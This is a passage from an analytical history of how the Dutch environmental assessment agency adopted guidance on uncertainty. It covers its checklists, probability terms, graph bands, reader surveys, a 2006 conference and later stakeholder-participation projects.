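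It is also hard to say whether the checklist uncovered anything new. Workshop participants brainstormed under the guidance's headings, with a handout of possible sources of uncertainty. These may have helped, but no other group did the same task without them. A simple test would have been to give two teams the same assignment, but only one of them the checklist, and compare their lists. Asking several analysts to fill in the matrix separately would have shown how much the entries depend on who makes them.

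### From a cell to a tool

The tool catalogue describes nine methods, from sensitivity analysis to PRIMA, van Asselt's method of working through several worldviews. For each method, it lists the purpose, the resources it needs, its strengths and weaknesses, and the mistakes to avoid. The catalogue's opening table has nearly the same rows and columns as the uncertainty matrix, but its cells contain the names of methods. An analyst who has placed an uncertainty in the matrix can therefore find methods for it at the same position in the table.

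For the question of which particles cause harm, the analyst would look in the cell for model structure and recognised ignorance, which lists model comparison, model validation, NUSAP and a checklist for model quality. This was progress, because in 2001 van Asselt and colleagues had found "no methods" for uncertainty about model structure. But the catalogue has instructions only for NUSAP and the checklist. It names some other methods without describing them, on the stated grounds that no standard procedure exists.

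If the analyst chose NUSAP, experts could score the evidence for the assumption that all particles of the same size are equally harmful. Van der Sluijs and colleagues recommend a pedigree analysis for this sort of problem, but they print scores only for emission figures, including those for PM10. They do not carry out the analysis on the uncertainty that the experts ranked first.

The introduction to the online version, PBL's *Toolcatalogus*, warns against reading the table too strictly, since many methods also work outside the cells that list them. With the switch between models, for example, a Monte Carlo analysis can be used to study model structure.

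### Eighteen thousand deaths

The last topic is reporting, on which the 2008 paper offers mostly general advice: make statements only as strong as the evidence allows, acknowledge ignorance, and discuss its policy implications with those affected. The paper includes no sample paragraph for a report on particulate matter.

A better example comes from the workshop, where participants practised with the software by listing reasons for and against telling a press conference that fine dust caused 18,000 deaths. The figure had come up when the agency presented its 2005 Environmental Balance to the press. One participant noted that the Balance did not contain the figure, and another that it could be derived from a table in the report with a few extra assumptions.

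They entered 18 reasons for mentioning the figure and 16 against. Supporters wrote that the public understands a number of deaths better than a term like "premature mortality", that European policy used the same estimate, and that it would attract attention and money. Opponents objected that the estimate came from foreign studies. It also implied that these people had died ten years early, a claim that depended on very strong assumptions that nobody could explain briefly. Several feared for the agency's credibility if the number turned out to be wrong.

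One opponent thought the figure of 18,000 deaths meant little because 130,000 people died each year anyway. But 18,000 would be almost one death in seven, and a claim that large is a good reason to explain where the figure came from.

Both sides had a point, and a few more words would have met most of the objections. A spokesperson could have said that foreign studies suggested around 18,000 deaths, that the number could be much lower if noise and poverty explained some of them, and that scientists did not yet know which particles were most harmful. That statement is short enough for a press conference and includes the uncertainty the experts most wanted policy makers to hear about.

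The participants also thought that such information tended to be in the wrong place. Eight of the 13 agreed that the background material of scientific reports for policy makers said enough about what was unknown, but only two thought the same of the main messages. They had different reports in mind, so this is a general impression. Six would mention limitations only if these affected the main conclusions, and seven disagreed.

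After the opening presentations, one participant asked whether that was all there was to the guidance. The organisers answered that it had a solid scientific basis and was meant to help people who did not know how to handle uncertainty in their studies. The participant remained sceptical because RIVM and the agency had recently made statements that did not follow the guidance, even though it already existed. Petersen admitted that following the guidance was harder in practice than in theory and that writing it down was not enough.

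## Making the checklist part of the agency's routine, 2003 to 2008

The agency made use of the guidance compulsory, trained its staff, and in 2005 changed how the Environmental Balance presented uncertainty. The people who wrote the guidance had not expected analysts to use it just because it existed, and van der Sluijs and colleagues wrote in 2008 that introducing it took much more than circulating the documents.

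### Orders, training and a support unit

Top management had ordered the guidance and later endorsed it. The agency's own methodology group led the work on the mini-checklist and the quickscan, so the forms most analysts would see first came from colleagues rather than a university. The agency made using the guidance a compulsory part of its quality assurance procedures, trained its staff in the necessary skills, and had a methodological support unit to advise project teams.

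The support unit resembles the "uncertainty analysts" that van Asselt and colleagues proposed in 2001. They also wanted every project plan to reserve time and money for uncertainty, but the 2008 paper mentions no such rule. According to van der Sluijs and colleagues, the agency "consciously managed" a change of culture between 2003 and 2005. They don't describe how, which is unfortunate because another institute would find the change of culture harder to copy than the forms.

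It is also hard to tell how much effort this took, because no figures seem to have been published for the number of staff trained, the number of projects that used the guidance or the time it took per project. Neither their paper nor the agency's annual report for 2005, Milieu- en Natuurplanbureau's *Externe Voortgangsrapportage Werkprogramma 2005* (2006), gives them.

According to the annual report, the agency shrank from 217 to 208 full-time posts during 2005, partly because of budget cuts. A day of training for everyone would have taken about one person's working year. The report lists almost fifty products for 2005, including several unplanned ones, such as an assessment of the GroenLinks party's proposals on air quality. It does not record which of them had gone through the checklist. The accounts show €2.9 million for the environmental Balances and Outlooks but have no separate line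 for the guidance or the training.

The agency also planned to end the research programme behind the guidance within two years, because the results were good enough for its own use. After that, the guidance would depend more on ordinary project teams and less on researchers with a special interest in uncertainty.

### Compulsory, but not always used

In the foreword to *Participeren in onzekerheid* (Turnhout and Leroy, 2004), a literature study the agency had commissioned, Petersen wrote that more and more project teams were using the guidance. The annual report for 2005 stated that staff were actively applying it. But van der Sluijs and colleagues admitted that five years after the launch, not all projects fully used it.

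This could mean that some teams skipped the guidance or used only part of it. The 2008 paper mentions no check on whether teams complied and no consequence for those that did not.

Turnhout and Leroy had expected this problem. Research on public policy suggested to them that people almost always adapt a policy when they carry it out, so they cared more about how analysts used the guidance than whether they used it. They hoped it would make analysts reflect. A compulsory form can easily have the opposite effect, as the minister Pronk had argued in 1999 when he warned that yearly audits would become routine. But a voluntary form would mostly attract analysts who were already careful. The agency was probably right to make at least the short form compulsory, though it would have learned more if it had also counted who used it and read what they wrote.

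Van der Sluijs and colleagues claimed that the agency's reports had improved, citing *Uncertainty communication in environmental assessments* (Wardekker, van der Sluijs and colleagues, 2008). The experiments in that paper tested how readers interpreted the 2005 Environmental Balance. Because they tested only one edition, they can't show that it was better than its predecessors, which would require comparing the editions themselves.

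### The Environmental Balance before and after

Turnhout and Leroy had quickly scanned the editions of the Balance from 1997 to 2002. In 1997 and 1998, RIVM expressed uncertainty mainly with words such as "seem", "approximately" and "probably", and none of the graphs showed it. After the scandal, the 1999 edition had a text box on greenhouse gas emissions and marked uncertainty in some of its graphs. The next three editions were much the same. The fifth Environmental Outlook, of 2000, had a section on scenarios and uncertainties, but Turnhout and Leroy saw little sign that its lessons had been applied in the Balance. They cautioned that they could not draw firm conclusions from such a quick scan.

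In the foreword to the 1999 edition, RIVM assured readers that it had carefully weighed the uncertainties in the figures when drawing its conclusions, "as in previous years". Readers could not see how large the uncertainties were or which conclusions they affected.

The 2005 edition, *Milieubalans 2005* (Milieu- en Natuurplanbureau, 2005), treats ammonia very differently. In a few lines, the summary gives a range of 104 to 145 kilotonnes for emissions in 2010 and a "fifty-fifty" chance of staying under the European ceiling. It adds that a recent field study had found that working manure into the soil reduced emissions less than analysts had assumed. If that study proved representative, both the range and the probability would be too optimistic.

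This comparison is a little unfair to the older edition, because a foreword and a summary have different purposes. But the 2005 edition also has tables with margins for most of the main emissions and a three-page annex on uncertainty. In 1999 the reviewer Wim Turkenburg suspected that RIVM's 3% uncertainty for annual carbon dioxide emissions was too low, and the 2005 annexes put it at 5%.

The guidance deserves some of the credit, because the annex lists it as the source of the methods and terms. But the annex also says the guidance drew partly on international rules for reporting emissions, so some of the margins might have appeared without it. Wardekker and van der Sluijs (2006) describe the 2005 edition, which came out two years after the guidance, as the start of a process of improvement.

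### Seven terms and three colours

The Balance is supposed to help the lower house judge the government's environmental policy in its yearly debate in May, so the most important question is usually whether the country will meet a target. In 2005 the agency answered it with a fixed scale of terms, adapted from the IPCC's. It matched the colours in its overview tables to the terms:

| Dutch term | English equivalent | Chance of meeting the target | Colour |
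|---|---|---|---|
| Nagenoeg zeker | Virtually certain | Over 99% | Green |
| Zeer waarschijnlijk | Very likely | 90–99% | Green |
| Waarschijnlijk | Likely | 66–90% | Green |
| Fifty-fifty, or circa 50% | Medium likelihood | 33–66% | Yellow |
| Onwaarschijnlijk | Unlikely | 10–33% | Red |
| Zeer onwaarschijnlijk | Very unlikely | 1–10% | Red |
| Nagenoeg uitgesloten | Exceptionally unlikely | Under 1% | Red |

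The agency had earlier recommended *mogelijk* ("possible") for the middle category. It dropped the word because anything with a chance above zero is possible.

The Balances of 1997 and 1998 had also used "probably", but without defining it, so writers and readers could interpret it as they liked. A fixed definition lets readers notice when the agency contradicts itself. *Onzekerheden in de referentieramingen*, a background report on the emission projections by the agency (Milieu- en Natuurplanbureau), concluded that the Netherlands would probably meet its ammonia target. On the fixed scale that means a chance of at least 66%, whereas the Balance gave "fifty-fifty". Without fixed terms, few readers would have noticed the discrepancy. The annex to the Balance explains that its uncertainty analyses differed from those for the projections on a few points.

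The Balance did not always keep to the scale. Its summary stated that the country would "hoogstwaarschijnlijk" (most probably) miss the European targets for environmental quality, and that it would "vrijwel zeker" (almost certainly) comply with the nitrate rules if groundwater were tested in a different way. Neither term is in the table. The Balance also stated, without giving a probability, that the country would miss its target for saving energy.

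A more serious flaw in the colours is that yellow means either that the chance of meeting the target is about 50% or that nobody can determine it yet. A minister might respond to the first with somewhat stricter measures and to the second with research. The uncertainty matrix distinguishes the two, but the table that busy readers were most likely to look at showed them in the same colour.

### Which uncertainty belongs in a graph

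Emissions forecasts are subject to projection uncertainty, which is about future developments such as electricity use, and monitoring uncertainty, which is about the official inventory of what the country already emits. Wardekker and colleagues explain that the agency showed only projection uncertainty when a target was a percentage cut from an earlier year, but showed both kinds when the target was a fixed number of tonnes.

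Greenhouse gases had a relative target. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the Netherlands had to bring its emissions in 2008–2012 to 6% below those of 1990. The inventory gave 212 megatonnes (million tonnes) for 1990, and the agency projected 217 for 2010, give or take 10, a rise of 2.4% before counting any reductions bought abroad. If better measurements later showed that the inventory had been 5% too low in every year, the figures would become about 223 and 228, still a rise of 2.4%. Because this kind of error cancels out, the agency left it out of the graph.

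The European ceiling for Dutch ammonia emissions was fixed at slightly below 130 kilotonnes. The inventory gave 130 for 2003. If better measurements raised that figure by 10%, to 143, the ceiling would not change and the country would have much more to do. The annexes put the monitoring uncertainty for ammonia at 17%, based on the year 2000. Applied to 2003, this gives a range of roughly 108 to 152, so the Dutch could not be sure whether they were already under the ceiling. The projected range for 2010, 104 to 145, is hardly wider in percentage terms. This suggests that most of the uncertainty about the target came from not knowing how much ammonia the country was already emitting, and that an official who wanted a firmer answer should have paid for better measurements before better forecasts of farming.

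The rule is sensible, but it relies on the errors being the same in both years. The annex describes the rule more carefully than Wardekker and colleagues' summary does, saying that the agency ignored only the systematic part of the monitoring uncertainty. Even systematic errors cancel completely only if the mix of gases stays the same, and it had changed. Between 1990 and 2003, carbon dioxide rose from 158 to 177 megatonnes while the other greenhouse gases fell from 54 to 37. The inventory's estimates for the other gases were much less certain, with a margin of 50% for nitrous oxide. The agency's table put the change in total emissions over those years at +1%, give or take 4 percentage points, so emissions might have fallen by 3% or risen by 5%.

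The reasoning also fails once the target is set in tonnes instead of as a percentage. The Balance had already converted the Kyoto target into a ceiling of 200 megatonnes a year. If that ceiling became binding, any later correction to the 2010 inventory would change the gap between emissions and the ceiling by the full amount of the correction.

The graphs left out other uncertainties. The projections assumed that the government would keep to the policies it had adopted, and they used a single economic scenario. The agency justified using one scenario by noting that its scenarios hardly diverged before 2010 and that the margins around the chosen one were wider than the differences between them. The maps did not show uncertainty. Nobody had worked out the monitoring uncertainty for emissions of fine dust, then one of the most disputed subjects in Dutch environmental policy, and the annex recommended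 an analysis.

The agency also made mistakes. One footnote gives a range of 204 to 216 megatonnes for greenhouse gas emissions in 2003, based on an uncertainty of 5%. The preceding table gives that year's total as 214 megatonnes, and 5% either side of that is about 203 to 225. The agency kept working on its margins and published a separate background report on the uncertainties in the 2006 edition's emission projections.

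### Disease burden at RIVM

In his 2004 foreword, Petersen expected that adapting the guidance for other fields, such as public health or economics, would take little effort. The annual report for 2005 claimed that the guidance had "found its way" to the European Environment Agency, the European Commission and the US Environmental Protection Agency, but did not say what any of them did with it.

Better evidence comes from RIVM, which the agency had left in 2006. *Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment* (Knol, Petersen and colleagues, 2009) adapted the classification behind the uncertainty matrix to estimates of how much ill health the environment causes. Such estimates often use disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which add the years people lose by dying early to the years they spend ill, weighted by how severe the illness is.

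These estimates can differ widely. One study attributed 25–33% of the world's disease burden to the environment and another 7.5–11%. The first counted natural disasters as part of the environment, while the second counted only exposures that people had caused or influenced. A confidence interval around either result would not show this difference in definition. The severity weights are also debatable, because there is no true value for researchers to discover. Estimates of the weight for sleep badly disturbed by noise ranged from 0.01 to 0.12, where 0 is full health and 1 is death. For 100,000 people who sleep badly for a year, that range gives 1,000 to 12,000 lost years of healthy life.

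Knol and colleagues therefore added a category for uncertainty that comes from differing values in society. They also rated recognised ignorance separately for each source of uncertainty, rather than treating it as the far end of a scale. This helps with the particulate matter example, where the number of deaths had been classed as both statistical and scenario uncertainty. Knol and colleagues instead classed the risk estimate for long-term exposure to particulate matter as statistical, with some recognised ignorance. They classed applying an American estimate to the Netherlands as a scenario uncertainty, with more ignorance, because the air and the population differ.

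They also suggested a procedure for teams with little time. Researchers first list the sources of uncertainty, going through both the steps of the calculation and the categories of the classification so that they miss fewer. Experts then pick the most important sources, for example by each choosing the top 20% from a set of cards. Finally, the team looks up suitable methods in the guidance's tool catalogue.

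The study shows that the ideas were useful outside the agency, but they had not spread far. RIVM had commissioned the guidance, and two of the study's four authors had helped write it. The study illustrates the classification with eleven examples, mostly from published research, rather than using it throughout a new assessment. RIVM's health researchers had borrowed the classification and the tool catalogue, but the study gives no sign that anyone required their colleagues to use either.

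## What readers made of the uncertainty information, 2005 to 2008

The 2005 Environmental Balance used fixed probability terms, coloured tables and graphs with uncertainty bands. The agency then paid Utrecht University to find out whether readers understood these and had any use for them. Wardekker and colleagues published the results in 2008. Four of the five had helped write the guidance and the fifth had worked for the agency, so they were partly evaluating their own work, but the Dutch reports behind their paper include some unflattering answers.

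### Who took part

The agency had sent the Balance to about 3,000 people. For *Evaluatie van Onzekerheidscommunicatie in de Milieubalans 2005* (Wardekker and van der Sluijs, 2006), the researchers invited some 200 readers, and 45 responded. Seven policymakers from three ministries and a province came to a workshop in The Hague in December 2005, and nine policy advisers, mostly consultants, came to another. The other 29 responded to an electronic survey, but two sent only a short comment, so the survey percentages are for 27 people. Nine risk management students who did not know the Balance had tried out the questions first.

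Each of the 27 respondents counts for almost four percentage points. The participants were also unusually interested in the subject. The policymakers spent four hours there for a €25 book token, and the researchers had favoured people who had reviewed drafts of the Balance. One official who declined wrote that uncertainties were "annoying" in daily practice. Wardekker and colleagues reply that departments had sent many of the policymakers to represent a shared view. But a department is likely to send whoever knows the subject best.

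The percentages are therefore weak evidence about the thousands of other readers. The misreadings are more useful, because a graph that confuses officials who work closely with the Balance will probably confuse busier officials too.

### Implications before sources

Nearly all survey respondents thought it important (52%) or very important (41%) that the agency reported uncertainty. They also chose the subjects on which they wanted such information, first for their own work and then for the Balance's main readers, policymakers:

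| Uncertainty about | For themselves | For policymakers |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental effects of policy | 70% | 74% |
| Severity of environmental problems | 67% | 59% |
| Whether policy will reach its targets | 63% | 70% |
| Environmental quality | 33% | 37% |
| Future policy developments | 22% | 41% |

The seven policymakers at the workshop saw the targets as the Balance's main subject and wanted broader information only on issues that were new, topical or controversial. The advisers wanted uncertainty margins for more of the figures because, in their experience, policymakers took the printed numbers as hard facts. Both groups noticed that the Balance contained little about uncertainty in the risk of industrial accidents, although assessing that risk consists largely of calculating probabilities.

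Twenty of the 27 survey respondents (74%) agreed or strongly agreed that the Balance should pay more attention to what uncertainties mean for policy. Eleven (41%) said the same about the sources and types of uncertainty, while 12 were neutral or had no opinion.

Analysts have to work out where uncertainty comes from before they can explain what it implies. They might find, for example, that much of the uncertainty about ammonia comes from the inventory of current emissions, and conclude that the country may need extra measures even if it seems to be under its ceiling. Most readers wanted the conclusion, so the uncertainty matrix is more useful in the analysts' files than in a summary.

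An agency that spells out implications also moves closer to giving policy advice. Wardekker and colleagues think it can avoid this by describing how solid a conclusion is and what would happen if it were wrong, while leaving the decision to politicians.

### How likely is "fifty-fifty"?

On the agency's scale, "fifty-fifty; circa 50%" meant a 33–66% chance of meeting a target. The researchers gave participants this term and several alternatives, and asked what range of percentages each one suggested. These were the median answers:

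| Dutch term | English equivalent | Median reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fifty-fifty; circa 50% | Fifty-fifty; about 50% | 40–60% |
| Circa even waarschijnlijk als onwaarschijnlijk | About as likely as not | 40–60% |
| Middelgrote waarschijnlijkheid | Medium likelihood | 50–75% |
| Zeer wel mogelijk | Very well possible | 70–80% |
| Te verwachten | To be expected | 80–100% |

The agency made a good decision when it chose not to translate the IPCC's original term, "medium likelihood", literally. Suppose the chance of meeting a target is 35%, so the country would fail about two times in three. A typical reader of "medium likelihood" would think the chance of success was at least even. A typical reader of "fifty-fifty" would also be too optimistic, but by much less. Wardekker and colleagues recommend adding an explanation when the probability is near either end of the range.

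They concluded that "fifty-fifty" worked fairly well. But all six policymakers who answered the question rejected it as a name for 33–66%, according to the workshop report, *Onzekerheidscommunicatie in de Milieubalans 2005* (Wardekker, van der Sluijs and Janssen, 2006). One thought it could mean anything from zero to a hundred. Nearly all the students also rejected it, while most of the advisers accepted it. The 2008 paper omits these verdicts.

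Nobody found a better term. The policymakers suggested "achievable", "uncertain" and "possible", which the agency had already considered and dropped. Some participants proposed simply printing the percentages. Wardekker and van der Sluijs warn that this could suggest too much precision if the estimate rests on strong assumptions. The objection is weak here because the agency had already committed itself to the same percentages in an appendix.

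A fixed scale also conflicts with people's habit of using stronger words for more serious events. At a conference in May 2006, delegates imagined they were weather forecasters in a low-lying polder, with a 20% chance of heavy rain that might cause flooding. *Dealing with Uncertainty in Policymaking* (Mathijssen, Petersen and colleagues, 2008) reports that they most often described this as "a good chance", although 20% is "unlikely" on the agency's scale. This is only weak evidence of the problem, because a companion question about how a farmer on higher ground would interpret "unlikely" did not produce the result the organisers expected from earlier research.

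The policymakers also said that the size of a missed target mattered more to them than the chance of missing it. A 50% chance of exceeding the ammonia ceiling by one kilotonne calls for a different response from a 50% chance of exceeding it by fifteen. They suggested showing the probabilities of different emission levels in the target year, which would give both the chance and the size of a miss.

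The coloured tables worked better. Readers generally understood red and green but often misread yellow, which stood for both "fifty-fifty" and "cannot yet be determined". Some participants suggested leaving the box white or hatched when the chance was unknown.

### Bands that start in different places

The vertical axis of the greenhouse gas graph began at zero, so a margin of 10 megatonnes either way looked like a thin strip. One policymaker described the uncertainty in this graph as "noise", while another thought it was too large to say anything valid about the target. Three policymakers judged from the graph that the country would probably meet its domestic target, three put the chance at fifty-fifty, and one thought it unlikely.

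The shapes of the bands were also confusing. The band for greenhouse gases showed only projection uncertainty, so it started with no width and widened over time. The band for nitrogen oxides, whose emissions had a fixed ceiling, included monitoring uncertainty and was wide from the start. One policymaker concluded that past emissions of nitrogen oxides were uncertain but those of carbon dioxide were apparently settled. Both inventories were uncertain, but the agency had left this uncertainty out of the greenhouse gas graph. After reading the agency's explanation, only three of the seven said the difference was clear to them.

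According to the 2008 paper, the policymakers, advisers and survey respondents all wanted the agency to report both kinds of uncertainty for every target. The answers in the Dutch reports are less clear. The policymakers split three to three with one undecided, but they supported reporting both in principle during the discussion. In the survey, 41% agreed that graphs should always show both.

When the researchers showed them a greenhouse gas graph with both kinds of uncertainty, almost all the policymakers rejected it. One said a layperson would wonder how the agency could make statements about the future if it did not know what emissions had been in the past. That question is reasonable, and leaving out the monitoring uncertainty stops readers from asking it but does not answer it.

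Seventeen of the 27 survey respondents wanted graphs to distinguish between projection uncertainty and monitoring uncertainty. One suggestion was to draw the first as a grey band and the second as an error bar. Others were to print separate graphs or to put an interactive graph online.

### The changing figure for 1995

Readers also had trouble with figures for past years that changed from one edition to the next. In the Balances published between 1996 and 2002, the estimate of Dutch ammonia emissions in 1995 ranged from about 150 to 200 kilotonnes.

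Nobody can measure all the ammonia that escapes from fields and sheds, so analysts calculate it. They use a model to estimate how much of the nitrogen in animal feed ends up in manure, and how much of that escapes as ammonia, with different factors for different animals, sheds and ways of spreading manure. When new measurements change a factor, the analysts recalculate earlier years by applying the new factor to the old farm census. If the 1995 census counted a million cows and the factor rose from 25 to 30 kilograms of ammonia per cow, the estimate of the cows' emissions that year would rise from 25 to 30 kilotonnes, even though their actual emissions had not changed.

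The agency first published a margin for the 1995 figure in 2001. This margin covered only technical uncertainty, not a change of method. Wardekker and colleagues describe the effect of the recalculations as about the same size as the margin, but Van der Sluijs told the 2006 conference that it fell outside the margin. The revisions spanned about 50 kilotonnes, while the range that the 2005 Balance gave for emissions in 2010 was only 41 kilotonnes wide. That range was probably too narrow, unless the method had become much more stable by then.

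The policymakers found the recalculations very confusing and complained that the Balance did not always make clear that they had happened, or why. Nineteen of the 27 survey respondents wanted specific attention to recalculations in the Balance. Printing the old figure beside the new one, with a line explaining the change, would have met much of this demand.

A late correction to the 2005 edition made a worse impression. The Balance had said that the Netherlands would probably meet its Kyoto obligation, but an erratum lowered the chance to fifty-fifty, partly because emissions from fishing and the armed forces were now counted. One policymaker asked which other assumptions were wrong, and another wrote that the mistake gave little confidence in the Balance's thoroughness. Readers may accept corrections that come from new knowledge, but they are less forgiving when they think the agency could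 have known better.

### Pedigree charts

The researchers also tested ways of presenting pedigree scores. They first showed the policymakers a bar chart of scores for knowledge about the health risks of particulate matter. The policymakers found it unclear, mainly because one axis had no label. One policymaker said the chart was for scientists, not for policymakers and certainly not for politicians.

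The researchers then designed a simpler version, the Pedigree Chart. Each criterion has its own bar, which runs from red for weak to green for strong, with a mark at the average score. Lines can show how far the experts' scores differ.

The new chart avoids a flaw in kite diagrams, which can lead readers to compare areas even though the area depends on the order of the criteria. If four criteria score 4, 4, 1 and 1, the kite's area is over 50% larger when the two 4s are adjacent than when they are opposite each other, although the evidence is equally good.

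The policy advisers were very enthusiastic about the Pedigree Chart, and most wanted it in the main text. In the survey, 51% wanted such charts in the Balance and 19% disagreed. These results are encouraging, but participants in the policymakers' workshop had seen only the earlier version. Wardekker and colleagues report whether people liked the chart but not whether they read it correctly, and they acknowledge that labels such as "proxy" and "empirical basis" would need explaining or replacing.

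The Balance already had a simpler alternative, a rating of the level of knowledge under a graph of the illness caused by environmental problems. The advisers found this rating useful but pointed out that readers might expect a low level of knowledge to go with a wide error bar. However, analysts can calculate a narrow error bar from poor evidence.

### The unread appendix

The policymakers wanted only a little uncertainty information in the main text, all directly relevant to policy, with the rest in appendices or other reports. But six of the seven had not looked at Appendix 3, where the agency defined its probability terms, and the seventh had only skimmed it. They explained that they had helped prepare the Balance and often did not read the final version. The advisers had skimmed the appendix and generally found it useful, so van der Sluijs exaggerated slightly when he told the conference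 that nobody had read it.

The advisers wanted as much uncertainty information as possible in the main text, because policymakers would not look for it elsewhere. If officials ask an agency to put information where they do not look, the agency should not follow the request too literally. Only 19% of survey respondents thought appendices were a good place for information of less interest to the main readers, while 56% favoured background reports on the agency's website.

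Wardekker and colleagues' solution was "progressive disclosure of information", an idea they took from Ângela Guimarães Pereira and Serafín Corral Quintana. Each layer of a report, from the summary through the chapters to the appendices and background documents, is more detailed than the one before. The outer layers explain in plain language what the uncertainties mean for policy, while the inner layers describe their nature, size and sources in technical terms.

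For ammonia, the summary could say that the country might miss its ceiling and that a recent field study had made this more likely. The chapter could give the range and explain the study, and a background report could set out the calculation. Anything readers need to understand the summary, such as the meaning of "fifty-fifty", should be near the front.

A layered report lets different readers stop at different points, but someone still has to decide what belongs in the summary. During the editing of the fifth Environmental Outlook, analysts saw their nuances disappear for the sake of readability. An editor could also cut nuances from the summary of a layered report and argue that they were still in the appendix.

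In January 2008, *Uncertainty Communication* (Jeroen, 2008) announced a practical guide that drew on these workshops and gave the agency more detailed advice on such choices. The guide helps writers work out who their readers are, what those readers need to know, and how the uncertainty information might affect the policy debate.

### Why some readers were wary

Participants thought uncertainty information prevented false certainty and wasteful spending, but they also knew how people misused it. When the researchers asked the policymakers what they used it for, one said they hid it in an appendix when it was inconvenient and brought it forward when it suited them. Another used it to challenge undesirable proposals.

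Uncertainty information can also weaken a negotiating position. If a ministry admits that a measure will cut emissions by 2 to 8 kilotonnes, its opponents will quote the 2. Participants also feared that too much emphasis on uncertainty would cause unnecessary discussion and delay, and that some parties would use it as a reason to do nothing. A few suspected that researchers used it to protect themselves from blame.

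Several advisers and survey respondents objected that environmental reports included uncertainty margins while economic reports included few or none, which made environmental problems look more uncertain than they were. For this reason, one adviser wanted to move the uncertainty information from the Balance to the internet.

The conference report supports part of this complaint. The CPB did publish sensitivity analyses, and it used a cautious estimate of long-term growth, with a one-in-four chance that actual growth would be lower. But long-term budget estimates left out all uncertainties unrelated to growth, including those in house prices, interest rates and the cost of health care. It would be better for economists to report more of their uncertainties than for the agency to stop reporting its own, which would return it to the practice that had made RIVM vulnerable in 1999.

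Wardekker and colleagues mention preliminary results from Annick de Vries of the University of Twente, who found that policymakers often did not notice uncertainty information or did not know what to do with it. The seven workshop participants believed the information was useful, but even among them only three called the Balance's uncertainty information important to their work, and the other four were neutral.

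### The conference of May 2006

The agency, the CPB and the research institute RAND Europe brought policymakers and researchers together in The Hague on 16 and 17 May 2006 to discuss uncertainty in policymaking. In a poll of 118 participants, each person chose one of four attitudes:

- **Avoid:** uncertainty is unwelcome, and science should eliminate it through more and better research.
- **Quantify:** uncertainty is unwelcome but unavoidable, and science should measure it and separate facts from values.
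- **Deliberate:** uncertainty offers opportunities, and science should contribute to a more democratic debate.
- **Take part:** science and politics are inseparable, and science should be an influential player in public life.

Nearly everyone chose the second or third, in roughly equal numbers. Policymakers chose "quantify" somewhat more often than scientists did, but Wardekker and colleagues found that the difference was not statistically significant. If the groups had the same views, chance alone would produce a difference this large almost one time in five. Petersen nevertheless presents it as a clear difference in a summary of his talk in the conference report. The 65 people in the workshops and the survey had preferred "quantify" by about three to one. The conference probably attracted people who were more comfortable with uncertainty.

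The organisers had hoped to produce a guideline for policymakers, but the delegates thought it was too early. Rob Hoppe, a professor of policy sciences at Twente, noted that even the agency's guidance left the work to scientific advisers and did not make clear what part officials and politicians should play. Appendix 3 illustrates this problem, since analysts can define their terms carefully and some readers may still never see the definitions.

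Petersen and van Asselt ended the report by Mathijssen and colleagues with ten recommendations. Several of them call on agencies that advise governments to treat information about uncertainty as knowledge, to have people from other disciplines and from outside science review their reports, and to resist pressure to put numbers on uncertainties that nobody can quantify. Resisting that pressure would be difficult, because most of the policymakers in the earlier workshop wanted science to quantify uncertainty as far as possible.

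The two authors recommended that ministries train all staff, review how important projects had dealt with uncertainty over the past year, and appoint an uncertainty expert to act as "guard dog and whistleblower". They also called for "space for 'dissidents'". RIVM had suspended a dissident seven years earlier, but the two authors did not recommend how an institute should protect future ones.

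## What the agency's analysts found useful and burdensome, 2007 to 2017

By 2007 the agency's analysts had been using the uncertainty guidance for four years and were about to get a second one, on involving outsiders in their studies. Over the next ten years, several researchers looked at what the analysts did with this advice. Most of these researchers worked at the agency, and some had helped write the guidance.

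### Whom to involve

One of the six topics on the 2003 checklist was the involvement of stakeholders, the people and organisations with an interest in a problem. In 2004 Turnhout and Leroy, of Radboud University in Nijmegen, thought this part of the guidance still needed to be worked out.

They argue from the premise that more data cannot remove some uncertainties. When the evidence allows several interpretations, an expert's choice between them depends partly on values, and a chemist's values have no more authority than a farmer's. An agency that wants to treat such uncertainties fairly therefore has to consider more than one set of values. It can do this by building scenarios from different worldviews or by inviting people who hold those views to take part.

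How much these people should contribute depends on one's view of science. A team studying ammonia from manure might ask farmers which measures they would accept, if it believes that science supplies the facts and politics the values. Turnhout and Leroy preferred a "co-production model", in which outsiders also contribute knowledge and help choose the questions. Farmers could then tell the team that the machines for working manure into the soil get stuck in a wet spring, or argue that the study should cover farm incomes as well as ammonia.

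Turnhout and Leroy acknowledged that they had found much more research on participation in political decisions than on participation in producing knowledge, and little on whether participation made results more acceptable or legitimate. The agency still paid for a longer project at Radboud. In 2007 Leroy and Maria Hage produced guidance on stakeholder participation, with its own checklist.

Kunseler's *Challenges of dealing with plurality* cites Hage and Leroy, among others, for three reasons to involve outsiders in studies of the future: to get valid input, to test whether the findings are robust, and to win legitimate support. The last could conflict with the first two, since people who helped with a study may support it because they took part, even if its findings are weak.

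### Two experiments

In *Post-normal science in practice at the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency* (2011), Petersen, Cath and colleagues assessed the agency's progress by combining the views of insiders and outsiders and analysing two projects. At least four of the five researchers had a stake in the findings. Petersen and van der Sluijs had directed the work on the uncertainty guidance, Hage had co-written the participation guidance, and Kunseler had belonged to one of the project teams.

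They measured the agency against post-normal science, the school of thought behind NUSAP, and contrasted this with a "technocratic" style, in which experts work out the answer and hand it to officials. They thought the agency had started to move from the technocratic style towards post-normal science "unwittingly", in response to the 1999 scandal. That seems right, since nobody in parliament had asked the agency to change its philosophy of science.

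The first project concerned long-term options for sustainable development, which the agency explored in its Sustainability Outlooks. According to *Government expert organisations in-between logics* (Kunseler, 2017), a dissertation on the agency's work with stakeholders, the analysts identified people's values from the media, surveys and policy documents, grouped them into worldviews, and turned these into four scenarios covering transport, energy and food.

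Few outsiders took part, which was the main weakness. Petersen and colleagues still counted the Outlooks as progress, because the agency had openly presented choices as matters of value when it could have made them look objective. That is fair, but a survey respondent can't object that none of the four worldviews fits. Kunseler's team later wrote that such a study can structure a policy debate only if stakeholders feel that the worldviews represent them.

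The second project, The Sustainable City, gave outsiders a bigger role. It began in early 2008 to find long-term options for urban policy, because the team considered existing policy too fragmented. After interviewing 30 scientists and practitioners, the team chose three themes: health, liveability and energy. It then asked experts from various disciplines to describe a city they would like to see in 2040 and work backwards from it, a method called backcasting. For example, if no home is to burn gas in 2040 and a boiler lasts 15 years, the last gas boiler must be installed by 2025. The team combined the resulting stories with model calculations.

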